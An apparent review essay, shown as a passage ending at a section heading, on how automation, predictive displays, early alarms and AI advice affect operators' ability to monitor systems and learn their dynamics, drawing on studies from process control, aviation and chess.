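Most operators of automated systems spend far more time watching than controlling. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, asked whether people learn the same things from watching a system as from controlling it. Eighteen students saw a cursor follow a wandering target across a screen. Either the student or an autopilot steered the cursor. Occasionally the cursor became slower to respond, so whoever was steering had to act further ahead. The students had to pull a trigger as soon as they noticed the change. An earlier conference paper, *The Internal Model*, describes the method more fully.

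One group steered for three days and then watched the autopilot for three. A second group did the reverse, and a third watched for all six days. People who were steering noticed the changes faster and more accurately than people who were watching. Those who had steered first were also better at watching than people who were doing it for the first time. The third group did not improve in this way after three extra days of watching, so familiarity with the laboratory doesn't explain the difference. People who had watched first had some advantage on their first day of steering, but it was not statistically reliable and was gone by the second day.

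Kessel and Wickens argued that someone controlling a system can test a guess about it by moving the stick, and can also feel a change in the system through their hand. Later evidence casts some doubt on the second part. In *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on detecting failures, Gawron (2019) describes a follow-up in which the researchers expected a stick with no resistance to make people worse at noticing changes, but it did not.

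Gawron also reports contrary evidence. In a 1977 study by Ephrath and Curry, 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with different parts of the flight under automatic control. They were slower to notice failures in the parts they flew by hand, and the only failures they missed were in those parts. In 1981, the engineer William Rouse suggested that controlling a system helps people detect failures when it gives them useful cues and leaves them enough attention to notice those cues, but otherwise just adds work. That fits both results, since landing an aircraft is much more demanding than following a dot. It also fits another study in the review, in which people detected 70 per cent of engine malfunctions when they handled the engine task manually, and less than 40 per cent when automation handled it.

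The groups in Kessel and Wickens's experiment had only six people each, and their system responded within seconds. Controlling a tank with a long lag might teach people less, because they would have to wait to see the effect of each action. Still, the one-way transfer is the clearest evidence here that people learn something from acting on a system that they don't learn from watching it. An operator who acts only on alerts gets only narrow practice at control, since at the tank they would always close the same valve at about the same level.

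### Out of the loop

Researchers call an operator "out of the loop" when automation controls the system and the operator only watches. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, put supervisory control, monitoring and passive information processing in this category. They proposed sharing the work between person and computer as a remedy.

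Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how operators take over when automation fails, using a navigation task automated by an expert system. People made decisions more slowly after the system failed, and this slowdown was associated with low situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening now and what will happen next. The effect depended on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

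Situation awareness is different from a mental model, so this is not evidence that automation damages mental models. Wickens (1991), in *The Internal Model of Complex Dynamic Systems*, separates the mental model, which lasts, from the "mental picture", which is the model applied to the present moment. An operator's model of a reactor is the same whether the water is too high or too low, but the picture should be very different. Endsley and Kiris's participants had a poor picture. In Bainbridge's account, the operators who came in early to get a feel for the process were also building a picture, which took them up to half an hour, less time than anyone would need to build a missing model.

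Explaining a system in advance may not give people a mental model of it. Wickens reports an experiment in which one group learned what the eight variables of a simulated gas-mixing system meant physically, while another learned them only as abstract quantities. The explanation did not help people monitor the system, but a flow diagram shown next to the readings during monitoring did help them detect failures. People may have been unable to use the explanation until they could see which reading it applied to. Researchers have also tried feedback about how the variables are related and demonstrations by experts.

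Bainbridge's central irony is that automation takes over the routine adjustments through which operators used to learn the process, but leaves them the rare, difficult interventions that nobody knew how to automate. Operators of automated plants therefore need more training than their predecessors. She also noticed that former manual operators were supervising the automated plants of her day, and that later generations could not be expected to have their skills. Kessel and Wickens's results support her concern. If people become good monitors partly by having been controllers, a plant can run well for years because its operators have experience that new operators no longer get.

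### Better predictions and more trapped trains

If operators learn the dynamics, will they intervene well? In *Computational Modeling of Human Adaptation in Urban Infrastructure Management under Extreme Conditions*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured prediction and decision separately, using an online game about a flooding subway. The 51 participants, none of them professional dispatchers, saw the water levels at two stations but not on the track between them. In each round, they had 20 seconds to estimate the hidden level and then allow or stop a train. They lost 10 points for stopping it and 50 for letting it into a flooded section, which trapped the train and ended the episode. The game showed them the true level after every round. They played ten episodes of up to ten rounds each, without alerts.

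The average error in participants' estimates of the water fell from 30.2 per cent in the first episode to 21.6 per cent in the sixth, so they were learning to predict how it spread. But trapped trains became more common over the same period. The paper gives two slightly different sets of counts, which rise from 22 or 27 in the fourth episode to 30 or 33 in the sixth. In the seventh, 44 or 46 of the 51 participants trapped a train. Prediction errors then rose to 26.7 per cent, and people overestimated the water more than before. By the tenth episode, both prediction errors and trapped trains had fallen again.

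Lou and colleagues describe this as a cycle of learning, overconfidence, overcorrection and recalibration. Overconfidence is their interpretation, since they did not ask participants how confident they felt. Participants also still overestimated the water on average in the sixth episode, so a belief that the track was dry does not generally explain why they let trains through.

The shock of an accident in the seventh episode cannot have made participants overcorrect their estimates in that episode, because a trapped train ended the episode and so every estimate came before the accident. Earlier accidents might have had that effect. Lou and colleagues also ran a computer model that learns from stored cases through the same rounds. Its errors kept falling in the seventh episode, which makes it less likely that the episode was simply harder to predict.

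Learning to predict the water level did not make people good at deciding how to respond to it. They chose the mathematically better of two options at most 49 per cent of the time, which is no better than choosing at random. A forecast directly helps only with predicting the level, and judging how much risk to accept is a separate skill. The study used one game with one set of penalties, so the four-stage cycle needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

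### When the model shrinks to its best predictors

No operator keeps a complete model of a plant in mind. One proposal is that under a heavy workload, operators reduce their mental model to the few cues that best predict the system's state. This saves effort and usually works, but it fails when a cue stops predicting the state or had only appeared to predict it.

Besnard, Greathead and Baxter (2004) analyse how a coincidence can make a wrong model look right. When events follow each other as an operator expected, the operator becomes more confident in the model, even if the events happened for other reasons. Their example is the 1989 airliner crash at Kegworth, England. A fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737. The crew suspected the right engine and throttled it back, and the smoke and vibration eased. They took this as confirmation and shut the right engine down.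 But they had also disconnected the autothrottle, which had been sending more fuel to the damaged left engine, and that engine had steadied at lower power. The left engine failed on the approach, and 47 people died.

If an operator closes a valve every time an alert predicts an overflow, even the false alerts seem to have prevented one. The operator can then wrongly conclude that the alerts are accurate.

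A reliable alert may also become the best predictor in the operator's simplified model, though this is an inference that neither Besnard and colleagues nor the experimenters above tested. At the tank, the alert predicts an overflow better than a quick look at the gauge, and it takes no effort to use. A busy operator could manage with a model of only the alert and the valve. The model would no longer include the rate of rise or the valve's lag, and the operator wouldn't notice the omission until the lag changed.

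If the inference is right, a more reliable alert could leave people knowing less about the process. Frequent false alarms give operators a reason to watch other cues, as Dixon and colleagues' participants apparently did when they kept checking the gauge. An experimenter could test this by training two groups under heavy load, one with a perfect alert and one with a mediocre alert, then removing the alerts. The group with the perfect alert should do better during training and worse afterwards. The difference should shrink when people have plenty of spare attention, because they would have less need to simplify.

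## Do forecasts and early warnings teach operators the system?

If busy operators have a reliable alert, their mental model may no longer include the process. A forecast could have the same effect, but there is also a good argument that it would teach operators about the process.

Forecasts may help operators learn slow systems, which are hard to learn because people have moved on to something else by the time an action takes effect. A forecast display can show the expected effect immediately. Suppose a tank's level is 64 cm and rising by 2 cm a minute when the operator closes a valve that takes 4 minutes to act. If the forecast accounts for this delay, it immediately shows the level flattening at 72 cm. An operator who expected the level to stop at 64 cm discovers the mistake while they still remember why they made it.

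The opposing argument is that forecasts spare operators the work that would teach them the system. Without a forecast, an operator who wants to know how long they have must read the level, judge how fast it is rising and divide 16 by 2. After doing this a few hundred times, they will have a good feel for how the tank fills. With a forecast, they just read the answer. Goillau (1978), in *Developments in Predictive Displays for Discrete and Continuous Tasks*, recommended predictive displays because people are relatively poor at predicting complex responses. He also warned that operators lose control skills they don't practise. He meant the skills of running a plant by hand, but predicting what the plant will do is also a skill and could be lost in the same way.

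Which argument is right may depend on whether operators make their own guess before they see the forecast. Those who do can compare their guess with the forecast and then with the outcome, but those who read the forecast first have no expectation of their own to correct.

Operators should perform well while the display is on whether forecasts teach them the system or replace learning, so only a test without the display can distinguish the two. On that test, people who trained with forecasts should do better than people who never had them if forecasts teach, and worse if forecasts replace learning.

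### Extending the trend or modelling the valve

Operators can learn from a forecast only what its calculation includes. The simplest method extends the present trend. A more elaborate method runs a model of the process faster than real time and includes the actions the operator has already taken. The table compares the two methods' forecasts after the operator closes the valve at 64 cm.

| Minutes after closing | Level | Forecast from the trend | Forecast from a model with the valve in it |
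|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 cm | Overflow in 8 minutes | Level will stop at 72 cm |
| 2 | 68 cm | Overflow in 6 minutes | Level will stop at 72 cm |
| 3 | 70 cm | Overflow in 5 minutes | Level will stop at 72 cm |
| 5 | 72 cm | No overflow | Level steady at 72 cm |

For four minutes, the trend-based forecast looks the same as it would if the valve had stuck. This could easily lead an operator to repeat an action, like the one who opened the inlet a second time because nothing seemed to happen.

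The model avoids this problem but can be out of date. If the valve's lag has grown to 10 minutes and nobody has updated the software, the display will still show the level stopping at 72 cm while the water keeps rising towards 84 cm. An operator who keeps watching will see the level pass 72 cm and can work out that the valve has slowed down, but one who trusts the forecast and looks away won't find out until the water spills.

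Goillau ran five experiments on scheduling and continuous control. The predictors he tested included a perfect one and one based on a Taylor series, which extrapolates from the current value and how it is changing. The last experiment used experienced operators and a partly simulated chemical reactor in an industrial setting. His measures included the amount of product made, the time a variable spent outside its limits and the calculated profit. These show how well people control a process with the display, but not what they know about the process.

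Operators may get some of the benefit of a forecast just from seeing how readings have changed over time. Parush, Shtub and Shavit (2001) had people detect and handle local and system-wide faults in a simulated power plant. People responded faster when they could see this history, both with and without a prediction. An operator who has only a plot of past readings also still gets practice at predicting where they will go.

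A display can also show the rate of change, which operators usually have to derive from a plotted trend. Yin, Pang and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Rate-of-Change Cues in Trend Displays for a Process Control System*, asked whether showing it explicitly would improve performance. Yin, Wickens and colleagues (2015), in *Predictive Displays for a Process-Control Schematic Interface*, studied prediction on a diagram of the plant. A display that shows "+2 cm a minute" for the tank does the hardest part of the estimate but leaves the operator to work out how long the level will take to reach the rim. That might be a sensible compromise for learning.

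### Early warning of alarms in a distillation column

Some forecasts predict alarms instead of readings. Engineers in Singapore developed "anticipatory alarms" for chemical plants, where one fault can set off many alarms within minutes. According to *Proactive alarms monitoring using predictive technologies* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2013), they were meant to help operators make sense of such floods and act earlier. *Evaluating the effectiveness of anticipatory alarms for proactive process monitoring* (Adhitya, Cheng and Lee, 2013) then compared versions of the display to find the most effective.

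The later experiment with 61 students, in which early warning led to faster but no more accurate diagnoses, gives an example of what these forecasts contain. In one scenario, the pump that returns condensed liquid to the top of the column was failing. Less of the cool liquid reached the top, so the temperature there rose and set off an alarm after 24 seconds. Liquid also backed up in the drum that feeds the pump, setting off a level alarm at 80 seconds. The disturbance then spread down the column, and the pressure alarm sounded at 253 seconds. Students with early warning were warned of these three alarms at 10, 72 and 239 seconds.

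A student who watched this closely could learn how a weak pump disturbs a column. But the warnings gave only the names of the coming alarms and the time until each one, so the student still had to work out why a high temperature at the top would come before a high level in the drum.

Another scenario shows the limits of such a list more clearly. Losing the hot oil that heats the bottom of the column sets off the same three alarms, in the same order, as a fouled heater. To tell the two faults apart, students had to check the flow of hot oil, which drops to zero only if the oil is lost. A student who knew only that these alarms meant trouble at the heater could get half marks. When the oil failed, early warning made practically no difference to the average score (0.667 with it and 0.645 without), because students could not identify the fault from the alarms alone.

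The warnings came 28 seconds before the alarms on average, and students who used them opened the relevant trend about 14 seconds before the alarm. Adhitya and colleagues explain the overall result as people getting the same information sooner, so they reason the same way and reach the same diagnosis sooner.

That explanation fits the 21 students with the highest scores. Their accuracy was 0.94 in both conditions, and early warning cut their average time from 131 to 116 seconds. It fits the 20 weakest students less well, since their accuracy fell with early warning. They also opened fewer trends, 3.8 per task instead of 5.75, perhaps because the list of coming alarms made them feel they had seen enough. Adhitya and colleagues say there may be a trade-off between speed and accuracy. They suggest letting participants act on their diagnosis and measuring how long the plant stays in trouble, which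 would penalise a quick wrong answer.

Whatever the reason, the students who most needed to learn about the column looked at less of it. We can't tell whether they also learned less, because the only evidence of their understanding is their own ratings. After each task they rated how well they could follow the process, but Adhitya and colleagues report those answers for both conditions together. The students rated their grasp of the process dynamics only at the end, after everyone had worked both with and without the warnings. About 39 per cent gave their grasp one of the top two of five grades, while 77 per cent gave the predictions one of the top two grades for helpfulness.

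### Telling pilots how long they have

NASA ran simulator experiments on a simpler kind of forecast, the time until a reading reaches its alert range. Trujillo (1998), in *Pilot Mental Workload with Predictive System Status Information*, tested 12 airline pilots on a simulated flight from Washington to Paris. Each pilot dealt with four faults, such as a loss of cabin pressure or an overheating engine. Four pilots got only the ordinary alert. Four were told the direction of change, as in "CABIN ALT INC" for a rising cabin altitude. The other four were also told the time remaining, as in "CABIN ALT 7MIN".

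The cabin fault posed the same problem as the tank. Pilots could prevent the alert by descending from 37,000 to 10,000 feet, which took four and a half minutes. Five minutes' notice left a pilot half a minute to decide, and one minute's notice was too late. The countdown showed the time left before the limit, but the pilot had to know how long the descent would take.

The countdown also changed when pilots acted. If a pilot throttled back the overheating engine, its temperature rose more slowly and the time remaining increased. Such immediate feedback could teach someone how an engine behaves, but the pilots in the experiment were experienced and presumably already knew that less thrust means less heat.

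Trujillo measured workload rather than learning. On a scale from 0 to 100, pilots rated it at 28 with no forecast, 43 with the direction of change and 40 with the countdown. Only the difference between 28 and 43 was statistically significant. Pilots had procedures for when an alert sounded but none for a reading that was still approaching the alert level, so a forecast gave them more to think about.

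Every five minutes, the pilots also said what they were concentrating on. Without a forecast, they named the aircraft's position in 49 per cent of cases and the flight plan and its alternatives in 22 per cent. With the countdown, the share for position fell to 17 per cent and the share for the flight plan and its alternatives rose to 49 per cent. The share for the aircraft's systems rose only from 28 to 34 per cent. So the forecast mostly got pilots thinking about where to land, which is sensible but unlikely to teach them much about the fault.

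Pilots with either forecast rated their awareness of the aircraft's systems lower than pilots without one. This doesn't show that forecasts reduced their understanding, because the lower ratings could be more accurate. A pilot who has heard nothing about a slow oil leak has no reason to doubt that they know the state of the engine, while one who reads that the oil is running low knows that something is wrong but may not know what. Only testing pilots with questions that have right answers would show whether the lower ratings were more accurate.

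Trujillo, Bruneau and Press asked such questions in a later NASA experiment, reported in *Predictive Information*. They tested six private pilots and six non-pilots, who had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while spotting a failure in one of three simulated systems and correcting it with a checklist. The time remaining appeared beside the affected gauge, at the end of an alert message, or not at all, and each participant tried all three arrangements. On average, participants noticed failures after 33 seconds with a forecast and 64 seconds without one. With a forecast, they also started the checklist about half a minute sooner.

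When participants recalled each run afterward, they remembered the time remaining most accurately if it had appeared beside the gauge. Trujillo and colleagues think this was because the message there was simple. Putting a forecast next to the reading may well help people connect the two, but someone who remembers "1:20" doesn't necessarily know why the temperature was rising or what would slow it down.

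Non-pilots detected failures better when the forecast time appeared in an alert message. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that the message worked for them as an if-then rule, because it pointed to a checklist they could follow without understanding the system. This matches an alert-response rule, but nobody tested their understanding. The pilots, who were used to dividing their attention, did better when the time appeared by the gauge or when there was no forecast. The same information may therefore support one person's existing mental model and let another person respond without one. Each group had only six people, so this needs confirming.

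All the predictions in both NASA experiments were correct, so participants had no reason to check them and could not learn from a wrong forecast. *Predictive Features of a Cockpit Traffic Display* (Wickens and Morphew, 1997) also examined workload. In that study, 18 pilots avoided other aircraft using displays that differed in how much they predicted.

### Predicting that the automation will fail

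An alert can also predict trouble with the automation itself. In the earlier slow-leak example, the controller held the tank's level steady for 30 hours and then ran out of inlet capacity. An alert such as "Inlet fully open in six hours" would forecast that failure. It could also teach an operator the automation's limits, which they would be unlikely to discover by watching it succeed.

Gutzwiller, Clegg and colleagues (2013) tested an alert of this type in *Predicted Failure Alerting In A Supervisory Control Task*. Participants supervised automation that made plans, and the alert flagged possible anomalies in the planning. Some participants had the alert throughout training, while others got it only after some experience with the task. The alert sometimes changed participants' decisions, but it did not consistently improve their performance or make them better at rejecting bad plans.

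This is some evidence against the idea that operators only need to know when to be suspicious. One possible explanation is that an alert about a plan still leaves the operator to judge the plan unaided. At the tank, "overflow in 8 minutes" describes a state that anybody can recognise and most people would want to prevent, whereas "this plan may be faulty" is useful only to someone who knows what a good plan looks like. The plan alert would then mostly help people who already understood the task. Gutzwiller and colleagues' two training schedules come close to testing this, since people who received the alert later had some experience to judge it by, but that experience may have been too short for them to learn to judge a plan well.

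*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) shows how people react when a familiar alert fails to appear. In this Coventry University experiment, the researchers asked 24 people to monitor video from fleets of three to nine automated vehicles and call for help if one got stuck. Each video had a coloured border, a message from the vehicle and a timer showing how long it had been stationary. The border turned amber after a vehicle had stood still for 10 seconds. The researchers intended this to draw attention to vehicles that were more likely to be stuck, though it barely counts as a forecast.

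In each 15-minute trial, the researchers withheld the amber border from one vehicle's last stop. People intervened more often without it, both when the vehicle needed help and when it did not, although the researchers had expected them to miss more of the vehicles that needed help. Both differences were statistically significant. The alert therefore reduced unnecessary interventions, as the paper's subtitle says, but also necessary ones.

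Bogg and Birrell attribute this to a human urge to act and to resolve unfinished business, which the alert calmed by suggesting that the vehicle had detected the stop. Their instructions may also have contributed, because they told participants that amber meant the vehicle had probably stopped only temporarily and green meant it was not stationary. When the border did not turn amber, participants saw a stopped vehicle that apparently had not detected the stop, so it was reasonable to call for help.

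If that is right, participants had learned that the automation normally shows amber after 10 seconds, and they noticed when it did not. But interventions rose for both kinds of stop, which suggests that people became more willing to act rather than better at telling a stuck vehicle from a waiting one. The missing alert also always came at the end of a vehicle's run, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results.

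Participants usually followed the vehicle's own message. They called for help in 92 per cent of cases when it asked for help, and left the vehicle alone in 94 per cent of cases when it did not. People who follow the messages so closely get little practice at judging the traffic, but these participants usually had no better source of information. More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, and several participants said they could not tell how that was going.

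### How much of this is evidence about learning?

These experiments measured many things, but the table shows how far they were from measuring what people had learned.

| Study | Main measures | Nearest thing to a measure of understanding | Performance without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adhitya and colleagues, early warning | Speed and accuracy of diagnosis | Self-ratings, not reported separately for each condition | Yes, but in random order and not as a test of learning |
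| Trujillo | Workload, attention, skin temperature | Self-rated awareness of the aircraft's systems | Only by pilots who never had a forecast |
| Trujillo and colleagues | Speed, diagnosis, workload | Recall of each failure | Yes, but not as a test of learning |
| Gutzwiller and colleagues | Decisions about automated plans | Rejection of bad plans | Before the alert, for people who got it later |
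| Bogg and Birrell | Interventions | Telling stuck vehicles from waiting ones | One withheld alert per trial, with other cues still there |

These experiments provide almost no direct evidence on whether forecasts teach people how a system behaves, because none of them trained one group with a forecast and another without, and then tested both groups without it. The results are consistent with forecasts teaching people, replacing learning, or doing neither.

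The distillation experiment could still yield a rough answer. The researchers randomized whether each student used early warning or ordinary alarms first. If early warning taught students anything about the system, those who had it first should have done better with ordinary alarms than those who started with ordinary alarms. Adhitya and colleagues do not report this comparison. It would also have to allow for general practice, because students who had early warning first would already have completed three tasks before using ordinary alarms. Students also had only a few minutes with each display, which is very little time to learn how a distillation column works.

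The forecasts in these studies differed greatly. A list of coming alarms gives people little from which to learn the dynamics, so if early warning taught the students nothing, we could conclude little about forecasts in general. A curve or countdown that changes when the operator acts should have a better chance of teaching the dynamics. Trujillo's countdown did change in this way, but she tested it on experienced pilots and asked about their workload. A fairer trial would give beginners a slow process to control and ask them to predict what happens next.

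### Alarms that operators make for themselves

In every study described so far, a designer decided what to predict and when to warn, but operators sometimes decide this themselves. In *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000), Mumaw and colleagues report field studies of how operators at two nuclear plants monitor the plant during normal operation. The plants had different control rooms, but the researchers found much the same difficulties and strategies at both. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list several such strategies. Operators left doors open and put up sticky notes as reminders. They also changed alarm set points so the alarms would sound earlier.

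Moving a set point turns an ordinary alarm into a predictive alert, but choosing the set point takes knowledge of the system. Suppose the tank normally stands at 50 cm, can fill at 2 cm a minute, and has the old valve that takes 10 minutes to act. The designer's alert at 64 cm comes 8 minutes before an overflow, which is too late. An operator who knows the fill rate and the valve's delay can set an alarm at 56 cm, which will sound 12 minutes before an overflow and leave two minutes to spare.

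Here the alert depends on the operator's existing mental model. It can also improve that model, because the operator has in effect predicted that the tank level will stay below 56 cm. If the alarm sounds, either something is wrong with the tank or the prediction was wrong, and the operator has a reason to find out which. A ready-made forecast makes it easy to skip this comparison between expectation and outcome.

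The field studies were not designed to show whether operators learn by changing alarm set points. Operators who change them probably understand the plant better than those who don't, but they may have understood it before they changed any. Changing an alarm is also risky because other people may be relying on the original value. The MIT notes list alarm changes alongside deviations from "approved" procedures.

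Software can make the practice more deliberate. In *Heed*, Albrecht-Buehler (2008) designed a system in which people combine conditions on different readings to describe the situations they want to know about. The display shows, on a sliding scale, how much attention each situation deserves and whether that level is rising or falling, so users can estimate whether the situation will soon need attention. Users can adjust the boundary between what to ignore and what to attend to as they learn more. Albrecht-Buehler applied the idea to four different jobs, including looking after computer servers and watching for disease outbreaks at a veterinary clinic. These cases can show that people are able to describe their concerns in this form, but not that doing so deepens their understanding.

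An operator-made alarm also loses much of its value for learning when someone else inherits it. The next shift finds an alarm at 56 cm and learns to close the valve when it sounds, as they would with any other alert. If the tank begins to fill at 3 cm a minute, the alarm will sound only 8 minutes before an overflow, while the valve still needs 10. The operator who chose 56 cm could work out that the alarm now has to be lower, but the others would first need to know why it was set there.

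## Does telling operators what to do help them learn?

Operators who inherit an alarm set at 56 cm know when to close the valve but not why the alarm is set at that level. Software that gives intervention guidance can leave every operator in the same position, including those who would otherwise have worked out the answer. But people also learn a lot from being told things. A new operator will usually learn about a valve's lag faster from a colleague's explanation than by trial and error. So whether guidance helps operators learn probably depends on what it tells them and what it leaves them to do.

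### Prescribing, explaining and demonstrating

Guidance can prescribe an action, explain how cause, action and effect are connected, or show how an expert handles the situation. The table applies these three kinds of guidance to the tank, where the level rises 2 cm a minute towards a rim at 80 cm and the valve takes 4 minutes to act. It also includes a signal that only draws the operator's attention.

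| Help | Example at the tank | What it could teach about a slower valve |
|---|---|---|
| Attention signal | "Look at the tank now" | Whatever the operator notices by looking |
| Prescription | "Close the inlet valve now" | Nothing |
| Explanation | "The level keeps rising for 4 minutes after you close the valve" | A slower valve has to be closed earlier |
| Demonstration | A recording of an expert who closes the valve at 66 cm and watches the level stop at 74 cm | The same, if the viewer notices the wait |

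An operator who understands the explanation can work out the latest safe moment to act:

highest safe level for closing the valve = rim − rate of rise × valve lag.

This gives 72 cm with the 4-minute valve, 60 cm if the lag grows to 10 minutes, and 64 cm if the level instead rises twice as fast. A one-sentence explanation covers all three cases, while a prescription covers only the current one. To use the explanation, though, the operator has to notice that something has changed and do the arithmetic while the tank fills. A correct prescription saves them that work, which is why designers attach prescriptions to urgent alerts and some medical alerts include a treatment protocol.

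Researchers who study dynamic decision making use other terms for help. Outcome feedback is information about how things turned out, such as "the tank overflowed". Cognitive feedback is information about how the task works, such as how the inflow and the valve's lag affect the level. Feedforward is advice people receive before they act, such as a list of rules or an expert's example.

### The best move and the moves after it

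Chess is convenient for comparing kinds of guidance because a computer can find very strong moves and score everything the player does afterwards. For their working paper *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*, Poulidis, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2025) had about 300 players from 55 countries play full games. The players ranged from amateurs to elite professionals, and 36 held master titles. In some games, an AI tool showed them the best move at certain critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, the tool flagged those moments as important without suggesting a move (an "attention signal"). In the remaining games, players had no help.

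The researchers summarise their results in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*. Action signals improved the immediate move more than attention signals did, but players who received them made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the following, unaided moves. Attention signals made players slow down and think about the flagged move, and those players also played better afterwards. Both signals were better than no help.

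Expert players got over 70 per cent of the benefit of an action signal from an attention signal, which told them only that a moment was critical. Less experienced players benefited less from the attention signal, presumably because they often couldn't find the right move even when they knew there was one.

The researchers call the poorer play after an action signal the "uncharted waters" effect. They think the signal interrupts players' thinking and reduces their effort, and one participant admitted to getting lazy and no longer calculating. But the new position could also explain the poorer play. A strong move is often the first step of a plan, and a player who did not find that step may not know the next one, so they could struggle even after thinking hard.

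The best guidance depends on which explanation is right. If the problem is a lack of effort, making players think for a minute before they play the suggested move should help. If the plan is beyond them, the pause should help much less, and they would be better off with a weaker move that they know how to follow up.

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) turns the second idea into a rule for choosing advice. A chess engine such as Stockfish rates a move on the assumption that the best possible play follows, but a person's later moves will be weaker. Let Q(s, a) be the expected result if a player in position s makes move a and then plays as usual. An adviser who can step in only once should recommend the move with the highest Q, because the player will make every later move alone. For an adviser who can step in several times, the paper proposes an approximation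 that prioritises positions where the person's likely choice differs from the move their own value function rates highest.

The same reasoning applies to a plant. Suppose a bold correction saves 10 minutes of production if the operator follows it up properly but only 2 minutes otherwise, while a cautious one saves 7 minutes either way. The bold correction is better for an operator who follows up properly nine times out of ten, because it saves 9.2 minutes on average. The cautious correction is better for an operator who does so only half the time, because the bold one would then save an average of 6 minutes.

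*Value-Aware Interventions* tests its approach in simulated games, using models of how people play. The calculation treats the person's way of playing as fixed, whereas a teacher would hope to change it. An operator who always gets the cautious advice never gets to practise the follow-up to the bold correction, and may go on needing cautious advice for years.

The experiment with 300 players does not settle whether action signals make people worse at chess, because it measured later moves in the same game. A player who is confused for ten moves may be just as strong the next day, or might even improve by studying the suggested move after the game and understanding it. To find out, researchers would have to test people some time after the help ended.

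### Three months with a help button

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a longer study by three of the same researchers. More than 200 students in chess clubs trained with an AI tutor for three months. All received automatic tips at strategic moments in their games. The researchers let some students, chosen at random, also ask for more help whenever they liked, including a tip that revealed the best next move.

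Students who had only the automatic tips improved by 64 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for students who could also ask for help. The gap remained when the researchers retested the students weeks after the training.

The students used the extra help sparingly at first, but by the end of the three months they were asking for the best move every three or four moves. Many knew that this was bad for them, and one pointed out that the option wouldn't help them win games against people later on. Strong players overused it too, as did students who played because they enjoyed chess, though somewhat less.

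This is much better evidence about learning than the single games, since the researchers assigned students at random and tested them after a delay. But it doesn't isolate the effect of a prescription, because the two groups differed both in the kind of help they could get and in who decided when they got it. A tutor that revealed the best move automatically but rarely might do little harm. Every group had AI help, so we also can't tell how much students learned from the automatic tips.

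In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues report that school mathematics students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did worse when they later worked without it. Safeguards in a tutoring version largely prevented this.

Unlike the chess students, operators usually can't decide how often to ask for guidance, because it comes with the alert. That removes the temptation to ask for help, but operators may never get to try a problem by themselves first.

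### Taking over diagnosis, choice and execution

An operator handling a fault has to find the cause, decide what to do and then do it. An aid can take over some or all of this work, and researchers call the share it takes over the degree of automation. The degree rises when the aid does more within one step or takes over later steps.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three degrees of automation. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated space capsule's life-support system, which normally ran by itself. When something such as a valve or sensor broke, an alarm came on. The student then had to identify the fault, order the right repair and manually keep the affected part of the system within limits during the 60-second repair.

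The students first trained for most of a day and passed a test on the procedures. The next day they worked through five 40-minute blocks, each with six faults. Everyone did the first block without an aid. In the next three blocks, 14 students continued without one, while three other groups of 14 each had a different aid. In the last block, everyone was unaided again. The aids made a clear difference while they were available:

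| What the aid did | Average time to identify a fault | Average time oxygen was out of range |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 28.3 seconds | 143 seconds |
| Diagnosed it and listed what to do | 28.5 seconds | 138 seconds |
| Diagnosed it, listed what to do, and did it once the student agreed | 20.9 seconds | 103 seconds |

All three aided groups ordered the right repair on the first try in nearly 100 per cent of cases, compared with 91 per cent for the unaided group over the same blocks. On these figures alone, the aid that did everything was best.

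The last block tested what the students could do without the aid. All the aided groups diagnosed faults about as accurately as they had in the first block, and faster, so three blocks of ready-made diagnoses had not stopped them from improving. Students who had carried out the actions by hand were considerably better at keeping the oxygen within limits than in the first block, but those whose aid had carried out the actions for them were slightly worse.

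Manzey and colleagues call the signs of this effect weak, and they found a significant difference only after combining the two groups that had acted by hand. But the effect makes sense, because the students did worse only at something they had stopped doing. They kept practising diagnosis even though the aid gave them the answer, because the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong and told them to check it. On average they looked up 93.5 per cent of the readings they needed for a proper check.

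The most direct evidence comes from the group that received a list of actions. The aid showed these students what was wrong and what to do about it, and they only had to carry out the actions. They still improved at manual control, as did the students who had to choose the actions themselves. This counts against the idea that being told what to do always prevents learning.

This experiment is fairly weak evidence, though. The students already knew the procedures, so it shows that people can maintain and improve a skill while following instructions. A newcomer who had instructions from the first day might never acquire the skill. The last block also contained the same kinds of faults as the earlier ones, so students could have handled them by remembering the routine without understanding why it worked.

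A more automated aid can even leave people more involved. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and others, with much the same task, in which the most automated aid went ahead by itself unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. After the automation failed, people who had used this aid managed better than people whose aid had only advised them, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. They may have checked more because the wait was fixed, so agreeing quickly would not have brought the repair any sooner. In Manzey and colleagues' own experiment, by contrast, a student who agreed sooner got the repair sooner. However, time pressure and practice differed between the groups in the earlier experiment, so its result is hard to interpret.

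Only the final unaided block in Manzey and colleagues' experiment revealed any harm to manual control. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) had no such block. The researchers divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. The first group had basic alarms, the second had filtered alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had AI advice as well. The researchers recorded measures such as how fast each person cleared an alarm and whether the plant shut down. This design can show which support works best while people have it, but not what the fourth group learned from the AI advice.

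### Checking the advice without seeing that it is wrong

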